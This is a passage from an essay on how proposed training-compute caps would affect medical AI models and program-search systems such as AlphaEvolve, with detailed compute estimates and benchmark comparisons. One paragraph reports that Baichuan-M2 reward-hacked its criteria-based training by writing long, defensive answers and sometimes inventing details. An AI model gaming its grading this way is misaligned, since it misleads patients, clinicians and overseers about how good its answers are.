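Aguirre's hard limit would not have blocked any of these systems, at least in the versions that made them famous. Those versions pass the first step of the test, so they need no further testing under his proposal. The open question is whether their successors would also pass. Under a limit of 1e24, almost all of the systems fail the first step, with FunSearch the most likely to pass, so it matters whether smaller models can do the same work.

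### How the estimates go wrong

A precise-looking compute estimate can rest on speculative inputs. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives ByteDance's Doubao-pro a "high-precision" estimate of 2.5e25, calculated as six times the parameter count times the token count. *Compute-intensive models* marks both counts as speculative, so only the factor of six is well established. The token count comes from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of text and used a tenth of it.

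Published compute figures sometimes omit the largest component. Kripner and Straka point out that several strong theorem provers are fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and that the compute their developers report excludes the pretraining of those models, which took on the order of 1e24 FLOP. A reader who compared such a figure with AlphaProof's would greatly underestimate the compute behind the newer provers. Epoch includes the base model's compute in the total and records fine-tuning compute separately.

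Reinforcement learning is making it increasingly hard for outsiders to estimate training compute. The formula covers training on text that a developer already has. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its attempts, which takes two operations per active parameter for every token, and then trains on some of them, which takes six. Developers seldom say how many attempts the model made. Scher and colleagues give about 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and roughly 3e24 for V3. Both numbers are rounded, but the gap suggests that the additional training used several times the 1e23 FLOP that MIRI's draft would permit. Test scores don't help outsiders estimate training compute for such models either, because a model that thinks for longer scores higher without more training. For this reason, Epoch gives no figures for OpenAI's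 o1 and o3 or for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A small model's compute total can be almost meaningless without a clear counting rule if the model was trained on synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Suppose Llama 3.1-405B writes a trillion tokens of practice text and a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 4.2e22 FLOP. Writing the text takes 8.1e23, about 19 times as much, and training Llama took 3.8e25. Under MIRI's draft, only the first figure counts toward the new model's total, while Aguirre's rule adds all three, giving about 3.9e25, over 900 times more.

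In a system that calls several models, the largest usually accounts for most of the training compute. The co-scientist's agents are mostly the same model in different roles, so its training counts once however many agents there are. AlphaEvolve also uses compute to test candidate programs. Google DeepMind considers it practical to use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate, and a search may need thousands of them. If 5,000 candidates each took 100 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, the testing would take 7e23 FLOP. Most searches would use less, because AlphaEvolve drops weak candidates after tests that need less compute. Even 7e23 FLOP would be less than a tenth of a percent of Aguirre's limit, and it wouldn't count under the MIRI draft unless the tests involved training a model.

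All of these figures also go out of date, because developers often replace a system's base model but keep the system's name. Google can run AlphaEvolve on whichever Gemini model is newest, for example, and AlphaEvolve's developers expect newer models to improve it. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If a system's base model kept pace with that trend, the compute used to train it would be about 19 times as large after two years.

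The first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 and estimated at 4.6e26. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the largest runs had kept growing 4.4-fold a year from Grok-3, they would have passed Aguirre's limit around August 2025. They may have grown more slowly, since developers have shifted effort from pretraining to post-training and to computation at the time of use. As of October 2026, there was no known public estimate of training compute for any frontier model released that year. People outside Google therefore can't tell whether the newest versions of AlphaEvolve or the co-scientist run on a model that Aguirre's cap would ban.

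## What large base models add to medical systems

Google made Med-PaLM in three stages. It pretrained PaLM on general text, then fine-tuned it on a broad collection of tasks phrased as instructions to produce Flan-PaLM. Only the third stage was specifically medical, and it used 40 examples. Five clinicians created them by answering the kind of health questions that ordinary people ask and discarding the questions they couldn't answer well.

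Singhal and colleagues used those examples for a method they call instruction prompt tuning. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a short string of numbers that goes in front of every prompt and works like a few extra words. An ordinary written prompt with instructions and worked examples follows, and then the question. Forty examples can show a model what a good answer looks like, but they are too few to teach it much medicine.

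### Scale and tuning in the original Med-PaLM

Before adding the medical stage, the researchers tested PaLM and Flan-PaLM at three sizes. Their main exam was MedQA, 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where guessing scores 25%. They also used PubMedQA, where each question comes with a research abstract that contains the answer. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the compute estimates below are proportional to the number of parameters.

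| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | PaLM, MedQA | Flan-PaLM, MedQA | Flan-PaLM, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.7e22 | 25.7% | 35.4% | 67.6% |
| 62 billion | 2.9e23 | 40.9% | 46.1% | 77.2% |
| 540 billion | 2.5e24 | 58.9% | 60.3% | 79.0% |

The smallest PaLM scored near chance on MedQA. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 25 points to Flan-PaLM's score. General instruction tuning added almost 10 points at the smallest size but only 1.4 at the largest. MIRI's limit of 1e24 FLOP falls between the training compute of the two larger models, so a cap at that level in 2022 would have lowered Google's score on this exam by about 14 points.

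On PubMedQA, using the 62-billion-parameter model instead of the larger one would have lowered the score by less than 2 points, and the smaller model was about as accurate as a single human rater (78.0%). Scale seems to have mattered most when the model had to supply the medical knowledge itself, which suggests that a smaller model loses less if it can look that knowledge up. These scores are from 2022, and developers have since learned to make small models perform much better.

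Extra computation at the time of use also helped on MedQA. Having the largest Flan-PaLM reason through each question 11 times and taking the most common answer raised its score from 60.3% to 67.6%. That gain was about half as large as the gain from increasing the model from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and it required no training. On PubMedQA, the same method lowered the score by almost 4 points.

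Medical tuning did not raise the exam score. In a preliminary run with the same voting, the tuned model, Med-PaLM, got 67.2%. The benefit was in written answers to 140 questions from the public, which a panel of nine clinicians rated without knowing who or what had written them. The panel judged that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% for both Med-PaLM and clinicians. With tuning, potentially harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 5.8%, and answers that left out important information fell from 47.2% to 15.1%. But 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained something wrong or inappropriate, slightly more than Flan-PaLM's 16.1% and far more than the clinicians' 1.4%. The tuning apparently made answers more complete and more careful without adding to the model's knowledge. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences here mean little.

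Larger models did not always score higher in the paper. PubMedGPT, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers, scored 50.3% on MedQA, above Flan-PaLM, a general model with 62 billion parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PubMedGPT's developers had fine-tuned it on training questions from the same exam, while Flan-PaLM saw only five examples. Still, at modest sizes, training on specialized text could make up for a good deal of scale.

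### General models against medical ones

Google's next two systems used heavier medical tuning. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned on sets of medical questions, which raised the MedQA score to 86.5%. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab and colleagues reported 91.1% for Med-Gemini, a fine-tuned version of Gemini that searched the web when its own attempts at an answer disagreed. Both systems changed the base model, the tuning and the prompting at once, so we can't tell from the scores which change caused the improvement.

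Nori and colleagues (2023), at Microsoft, argued that the medical tuning was unnecessary. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, they took GPT-4, which had no special medical training, and changed only how they prompted it. Their method, Medprompt, works in three steps:

1. For each exam question, a program finds similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt as examples.
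2. GPT-4 writes the reasoning for those examples itself, so no clinician has to.
3. GPT-4 answers the question several times with the options in a different order, and the program takes the most common answer.

GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, beating Med-PaLM 2. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* reported that o1-preview, a general OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, did even better without any of Medprompt's prompting techniques.

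These results show that a strong general model can beat a medically tuned model with a different base, but they don't show what medical tuning would have done for GPT-4. Measuring the effect of tuning requires comparing a medical model with the model it came from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) makes this comparison for seven medical language models, with the best prompt chosen separately for each model. With three examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12.1% of the comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. Some earlier claims of improvement seem to have come from testing both models with a prompt that suited the medical one.

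I would not conclude from this that medical tuning is useless.

 

Medical training improved Med-PaLM's written answers, and it may help small models more. But most of the medical ability in these systems seems to come from general pretraining. If so, adding medical training to a weaker model probably won't preserve that ability under a low compute cap. Medicine also wouldn't need large training runs of its own, as long as someone is legally allowed to train or keep a good general model.

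Google's own work has moved the same way. AMIE, its system for holding medical consultations, began on PaLM 2, which Google fine-tuned partly on simulated conversations between doctors and patients. The version that talked to real patients in 2025 ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. Its medical specialisation comes from prompts and software that take the conversation through set phases and keep a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information.

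### Simulated patients and real records

A doctor has to find the relevant facts that an exam question would supply, so Google tested AMIE on actors playing patients. In those studies, it matched primary care doctors at diagnosis and in some respects did better. In August, Palepu (2026) announced a version that holds video consultations, again with simulated patients.

The AI co-clinician, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, also builds on Gemini. It is meant to work with patients under a doctor's authority and to answer doctors' own questions. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) report in *AI co-clinician* that it made no critical error in 97 of 98 realistic primary care queries, counting both wrong information and important omissions as errors. The Decoder reports that it scored 73.3% on 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, compared with 61.3% for primary care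 doctors with reference books. GPT-5.4, a general model with web search, scored 72.7%, a difference of about four questions. The gap was wider on open-ended questions, where the co-clinician had a quality score of 95.0% and GPT-5.4 had 90.9%. In simulated video consultations, the co-clinician trailed experienced physicians.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard-led study, used the records of 76 real emergency cases picked at random from a Boston hospital. The team gave o1, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians the same text from each record at three points and asked each for a list of likely diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which came from a machine. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

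| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available, and its lead over the better physician had nearly vanished by the time patients were admitted. The two physicians were internists, not emergency doctors, and every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*). The physicians also worked from text alone, without seeing the patient. Diagnosis is only part of emergency medicine, where the urgent decision is often what to do in the next few minutes.

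The same paper shows that a model's score may not carry over to the doctor using it. On six older diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians with ordinary resources scored 74%. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that a model's diagnostic accuracy on real data doesn't mean deploying it will improve care.

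### Real patients

AMIE's first test in a working clinic took place in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Raters who didn't know the source found AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the doctors', though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

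This feasibility study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. The doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit, which may explain some of the agreement between their diagnoses and AMIE's. The study excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. A stronger test may come from a nationwide randomised study of conversational AI in virtual care, which Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced with the provider Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

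The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. It reads what the officer types into the medical record and automatically gives advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an early study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

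*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of a nearly identical tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no significant benefit, and its results make a large one unlikely.

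The documented quality of care did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Better decisions may have helped patients in ways the trial was too small to detect, since few treatments failed in either group. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

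Much of the good advice also went unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. A larger base model wouldn't by itself make officers follow the advice more often.

### What a cap would have removed

OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed the training compute of GPT-4o, o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all three are very likely above 1e24 FLOP. If governments had enforced a cap at that level from the start, none of the clinical studies above could have used the model it did. Aguirre's limit of 1e27 would have allowed GPT-4o and o1, and almost certainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI co-clinician, like the newest versions of AlphaEvolve, could be above or below his limit.

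Under the lower cap, the notes and treatment plans in Penda's clinics would probably have been worse, but the trial suggests that most patients would have been about as well two weeks later. The cap would probably affect AMIE more, because without medical fine-tuning its medical knowledge comes almost entirely from its base model. None of these studies tested a model trained with less than 1e24 FLOP in the same role, so how much patients would have lost is a guess.

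Post-training may matter more than pretraining. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general models on 29 standard cases, and models built for reasoning scored highest. In the Harvard-led study, o1-preview had a median score of 89% on five patient-management cases, against 42% for GPT-4. On the six older diagnostic cases, the two models' scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models to reason, and that training, together with longer thinking when answering, may explain much of the improvement in management. If so, MIRI's separate limit of 1e23 FLOP on post-training could hold medicine back as much as its limit on pretraining. Under MIRI's draft, Penda could keep using GPT-4o for as long as OpenAI offered it, but developers might not be allowed to give an older model the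 training needed for another such improvement.

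## What medical models trained on smaller budgets can do

The clinical studies all used large general models, so the evidence on smaller ones comes almost entirely from written tests. By 2026, the best small models scored above 80% on MedQA, compared with 60% for the largest Flan-PaLM in 2022. They do much worse on harder questions, and there is little evidence yet that they can conduct a consultation.

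HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to ordinary use than an exam is. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on a Chinese medical model, describes the test as 5,000 realistic conversations with 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 doctors. Each criterion is something a good answer should include or avoid, and another language model checks whether the answer meets it. In one conversation from HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000, an obstetrics resident asks whether to raise a pregnant patient's insulin from 16 units to 20. The patient's glucose is above the guideline's limit, but a good answer also has to consider the danger of lowering it too far.

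HealthBench scores depend heavily on which model grades the answers. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, had three models grade their own 4-billion-parameter medical model, and it scored 74, 66 and 51. The five models they compared ranked in the same order each time. HealthBench can therefore rank models within one paper, but a difference of a few points between papers means very little.

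### Compute and scores

Google's MedGemma is a good worked example because Google has published the parameter and token counts of its base model, Gemma 3. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion tokens and the 4-billion version on 4 trillion. The usual formula gives:

- 27B: 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3e24 FLOP
- 4B: 6 × 4 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1e23 FLOP

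The larger model used more than twice the compute MIRI would allow and about 1/440 of what Aguirre would allow. The smaller one used a tenth of MIRI's limit. Neither figure includes compute for the larger teacher model whose outputs Google used to train Gemma 3.

Medical training on top of a base model can take very little compute. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports using between 2e19 and 4e20 FLOP for further clinical training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was about 0.05% of the compute Alibaba had already used to train it.

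The other medical models here also build on Alibaba's models. Baichuan-M2 uses Qwen2.5-32B, Baichuan-M3 uses Qwen3-235B (22 billion active parameters), and the two MedPsy models use small versions of Qwen3. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion. MedPsy-4B is small enough for a phone and has about as many parameters as MedGemma 4B, but Qwen3's long training run brings its total training compute to roughly nine times that of MedGemma 4B, just under MIRI's limit.

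OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives chip time instead of a token count for its two open-weight models. The larger took 2.1 million H100-hours and the smaller almost ten times fewer. At 30 to 50% utilisation, that is 2e24 to 4e24 FLOP for the larger model and 2e23 to 4e23 FLOP for the smaller. The estimate for the larger model looks too high, because with only 5.1 billion active parameters, the model would have needed at least 70 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, twice what Alibaba reports for Qwen3. The chips probably ran well below their usual utilisation, so the model could even be under MIRI's limit.

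In the table, the HealthBench ranges for MedGemma and MedPsy cover the three graders that Vitabile and colleagues used. MedGemma 4B's range is for its later version, 1.5. The last column gives a frontier model's score from about the same time.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MedQA | HealthBench Hard | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1e23 | 64.4% | 2 to 30 | o3: 93.3% (MedQA) |
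| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | undisclosed | 2e23 to 4e23 | – | 10.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 (Hard) |
| MedPsy-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7e23 | 75.1% | 25 to 54 | – |
| MedPsy-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6e23 | 84.4% | 29 to 58 | – |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3e24 | 87.7% | 13 to 43 | o3: 93.3% (MedQA) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | undisclosed | 2e24 to 4e24, perhaps less | – | 30.0 | GPT-5: 46.2 (Hard) |
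| Baichuan-M2 | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5e24 | – | 34.7 | GPT-5: 46.2 (Hard) |
| Baichuan-M3 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8e24 | – | 44.4 | GPT-5.2: 42.0 (Hard) |

Models trained with about 1e23 FLOP scored in the mid-60s on MedQA in 2025, and by 2026 models trained with just under 1e24 scored in the mid-80s. The closest evidence for 1e25 comes from models trained with around half that much, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4e24 FLOP and scored 90.1% in the tests reported in *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in those tests, 93.3%. Judging by this exam alone, MIRI's limit would lower medical AI performance by about nine points, and a limit of 1e25 would lower it by about three.

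The gaps are larger on HealthBench Hard, where gpt-oss-20b scored 10.8 and GPT-5 scored 46.2. Baichuan-M3 came close to the frontier. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.2 by about two points on both the full test (65.1 to 63.3) and the hard subset. But the developers' previous paper reported a score of 46.2 on the hard subset for the older GPT-5, higher than both Baichuan-M3 and GPT-5.2. Baichuan-M3 also took almost five times the compute MIRI would allow.

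The high HealthBench scores of the smallest models deserve some suspicion. MedPsy-1.7B beat MedGemma 27B under all three graders, although it scored 8 points lower on MedQA. Its HealthBench score reached its final level after the first stage of medical training, in which it learned to imitate Baichuan-M3's answers. Later stages improved only its exam results. The model may have learned what a thorough answer looks like faster than it learned medicine. Baichuan-M2 had a similar problem. When its developers trained it against lists of criteria, it found ways to score well without reasoning better. It wrote long, defensive answers and sometimes invented details. *Baichuan-M3* calls that training method "highly susceptible" to this kind of reward hacking.

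*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison that measured how often each of 61 models beat the others across 19 automatically scored tests. The smallest models won 37% of the time on average, large open-weight models 55%, and proprietary frontier models 65%. But size predicted results only roughly, since Qwen3-4B, the base of MedPsy-4B, won 48% of the time with no medical training, more than some models over ten times its size.

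Medical tuning looks more useful in the same comparison than in the earlier studies, where medical versions of general models seldom beat the originals. MedGemma beat Gemma 3 at both sizes. The smallest models may gain the most from medical training, which raised MedQA scores by 28 points for MedPsy-1.7B and 13 for MedPsy-4B. Both were trained on MedQA's own training questions, which inflates those gains, but MedPsy-4B also rose from 17% to 31% on MedXpertQA, a harder exam whose questions aren't among its listed training sources.

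### The falling cost of a medical score

Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA with a base model that took 2.5e24 FLOP to train. MedGemma 4B scored 64.4% with about 1e23 FLOP, roughly a twenty-fifth of the compute. It also answered each question once, whereas Med-PaLM's score came from a vote over several attempts. Google announced PaLM in April 2022 and Gemma 3 in March 2025, so the compute needed for a score in the mid-60s fell about threefold a year, the same rate Scher and colleagues cite for AI in general.

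That comparison favors MedGemma 4B. Google trained every Gemma 3 model to match the predictions of a larger teacher model, and it also used a large teacher's answers to medical questions in MedGemma's post-training. Those questions included 9,275 from MedQA's training set and 200,000 that the teacher wrote, compared with Med-PaLM's 40 examples. If the teacher's training is counted, MedGemma 4B might well have taken more compute than Med-PaLM, though Google hasn't named the teacher or published its size.

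Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data. MedQA has been public for years, and *MedGemma Technical Report* raises leakage as a possible reason newer models do so well on older tests. Vitabile and colleagues looked for overlaps and removed 157 test items, about 1% of the total across seven exams, but their ranking of the models didn't change. That is reassuring about exact or near copies, but such a check can miss student forum discussions of the same questions, and outsiders can't search the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

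MedQA has also become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. All the models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged 78% on it. On MedXpertQA, o3 scored 54.6%, MedGemma 27B 25.7% and MedGemma 4B 14.2%. None of the smaller models in the table comes close to o3 on that exam, although two years of progress may have made Med-PaLM's level achievable on a smaller training budget.

### Where small models fall short

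Rare diseases are probably the hardest part of medicine to fit into a small model. None of these tests isolates them, but general tests of obscure facts suggest how large the problem is. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, Gemma 3 4B got 4% right, the 27B version 10%, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.0 Pro 44%. Better training didn't help much with this. Gemma 3 4B far outscored the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model at mathematics (76% to 56%) but got less than half as many SimpleQA questions right. Similarly, the two gpt-oss models, without outside tools, scored within a point of each other on a 2025 mathematics competition but 15 points apart on HealthBench. Smaller models seem to retain reasoning skill much better than factual knowledge, which a doctor needs when dealing with a disease they have never seen.

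MedGemma 4B beats frontier models at some image tasks and trails them at others. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 70% to 43% at classifying samples of tissue under a microscope, and by 65% to 28% at grading eye disease from photographs of the retina. Google had trained it on 32.5 million tissue images and almost 200,000 retinal ones. The test images came from Google's own collections or from a dataset it had also used for training, which favours MedGemma, but the small model also beat o3 and Gemini on two sets of chest X-rays that were not used in its development. Google Research reports that MedGemma 1.5 matches a specialised model at describing whole pathology slides, but calls the new imaging abilities early and imperfect. On skin conditions, MedGemma 4B was 9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MedXpertQA's image questions, which require medical reasoning as well as recognition, it scored 24% and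 o3 scored 68%. Small models are suited to narrow skills with plenty of labelled images, but apparently not to working out what an unfamiliar image means for a particular patient.

Small models also used to be weak on long records, but the gap may be closing. The LongHealth benchmark consists of questions about patient files of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 words. In tests by Warner and colleagues, the smallest class of models averaged between 57% and 70% on its two main tasks, against 87% for large ones. MedPsy-4B scored 86% and 88% in its developers' tests, above MedGemma 27B on both. Many hospital records are far longer than these files, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a patient with twenty years of notes.

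A safe medical model must also identify questions it can't answer reliably. Multiple-choice tests can check this indirectly, because reordering the options shouldn't affect a model that can reliably answer the question. Warner and colleagues shuffled the options and found that smaller models' scores generally changed more. Smaller models' scores also tended to fall further when the team added one extra wrong answer. Both changes also caused problems for Grok 4, a frontier model, so size alone isn't enough. These tests don't directly measure whether a model would tell a patient that it was uncertain.

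The evidence for small models is weakest for consultations. In AgentClinic, a model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and decides on a diagnosis. MedGemma 27B did better than human physicians on one version, but Google found the 4B model unsuited to the task because it had difficulty following the instructions. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for questioning the patient on ScanBench, a similar test that its developers created from 303 cases. That was 12 points above GPT-5.2 and over 20 above experienced doctors.

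Baichuan trained Baichuan-M3 on the same sequence of questioning, testing and diagnosis that ScanBench scores, so the model's advantage is unsurprising. The doctors' low scores also raise some doubt about the test. They scored 40 on spotting dangerous symptoms, compared with 76 for Baichuan-M3 and 48 for Qwen3-235B, a general model from the same family as Baichuan-M3's base. The checklist may give credit for more questions than a competent doctor would think necessary. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that consultation skills depend heavily on specialised training. It is not yet known whether the same training would work on a base model trained with less than 1e24 FLOP.

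### Looking things up and thinking longer

The Flan-PaLM results suggested that small models lose less when they can look facts up, and newer models show the same pattern. MedGemma 4B scored 73% and o3 scored 80% on PubMedQA, which supplies the relevant abstract, but they were 29 points apart on MedQA. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, Gemma 3 4B scored 70% and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 83%, a much smaller gap than on SimpleQA.

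These tests give the model the right document. In practice, the software has to find it, and it may never search for a rare disease that the model hasn't identified as a possibility. OpenAI's results with real tools are encouraging, but they aren't from medical tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, access to web browsing and a programming tool raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 10.9% to 17.3%. That was higher than the larger model's score without tools (14.9%) but lower than its score with them (19.0%).

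Adding inference compute helps less. Longer reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned, such as the side effects of a drug it has never read about. OpenAI tested both gpt-oss models on HealthBench at three levels of reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high improved the smaller model's score from 40.4 to 42.5, while the larger model scored 53.0 at low effort. On the hard subset, the smaller model did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Warner and colleagues found that more effort improved both models on almost all of their automatically scored tests, so longer reasoning is useful for exams and calculations. But MedPsy-4B kept 97% of its average exam score when its developers limited it to 300 tokens of reasoning.

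A hospital bound by MIRI's limit would therefore probably do best with a small model connected to good medical references. MedPsy-4B is small enough to run on a phone in about 4 GB of memory, so a clinic could use it without sending patient data anywhere. Retrieval may not fix the weaknesses in consultation or judgment, and none of these papers tested such a system with patients.

### If research on efficiency stops

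Aguirre's cap would leave developers plenty of room to enlarge these models. Baichuan-M3 probably took the most compute of the models in the table, and it used about 1/200 of what his limit allows.

MIRI's research restrictions would largely stop work on better general base models, but hospitals and universities could keep improving the medical training. How much progress would stop therefore depends on how much comes from each source. MedPsy-4B scores 84 points on MedQA. The general Qwen3 model could already score 71, and medical training added the other 13.

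Research on medical models can be hard to separate from research on general ones. Vitabile and colleagues trained MedPsy with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that other researchers had developed for general reasoning models. They also penalised long answers, which helped cut the average length to less than a third of the base model's. If a medical team improved the algorithm further, developers of general models could use the improvement too, so the draft might not allow the work.

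Under the restrictions, developers could still use existing large models to train small ones, but MedPsy-4B already averages 70.5% across seven exams, close to the 74.8% of its teacher, Baichuan-M3. To improve it much further this way, its developers would need a better teacher, which under MIRI's draft would have to be a model that already exists.

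## Whether program search needs a frontier model: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A small medical model is risky partly because its mistakes can reach a patient. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve test every suggestion automatically, so a bad one wastes little more than the time it takes to test. A small model might therefore match a large one by making more attempts. This works on several well-known problems, but they are unusually well suited to small models.

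### One round of the search

The two systems share a loop. In AlphaEvolve, it runs as follows:

1. A database holds the programs found so far, with their scores.
2. The software picks one program as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. A language model proposes an edit, which consists of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
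4. The software applies the edit to the parent to make a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores the result.
6. The child goes into the database with its score, and the next round begins.

Better programs are more likely to become parents, but the database also keeps some weaker ones that work differently, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps and with the largest possible sum of radii. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version of AlphaEvolve that uses this sum as the score. Its starting program scores 0.96, and the best packing found by people scores 2.634.

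Suppose the model reads the starting program, the parent, and proposes adding an optimiser, a routine that repeatedly shifts the circles a little and keeps any shift that makes room for larger circles. The software makes the edit and runs the new program, the child. If the child crashes or takes too long, it scores −0.2, and if its circles overlap, it scores −0.1. A reply that repeats the parent scores −0.3, since the model could otherwise get a good score by returning a program that already does well. If the packing is valid, the score is the sum of the radii, perhaps 2.1, and the child becomes a likely parent for later rounds. The next edit might make the optimiser start from many different arrangements.

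The language model writes a program to search for a packing instead of working one out itself, and a single slow call to the model can set off a search through millions of arrangements. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve this way for every problem where they only wanted a good answer and didn't need to understand how the program found it. Ordinary computing does much of the searching, which ought to help small models.

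### What AlphaEvolve added and found

FunSearch found larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than anyone had before, and better rules for packing items into bins, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). It worked on one Python function of 10 to 20 lines at a time and needed millions of suggestions from its model. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives the budget for one FunSearch problem as 2 million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing.

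AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a file, in any programming language. Google DeepMind reports that thousands of suggestions are enough. Its prompts can include research papers and the results of earlier tests, and a language model can rewrite the prompts' instructions during the search.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving compounds for much larger matrices, because a computer can split them into blocks and use the same method at every level. AlphaEvolve found the method by changing an ordinary optimisation program in 15 steps.

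AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The largest possible number is called the kissing number. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve found a rule, only a few lines long, for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. MIRI's draft treaty would probably restrict this second use, because it makes general models cheaper to train.

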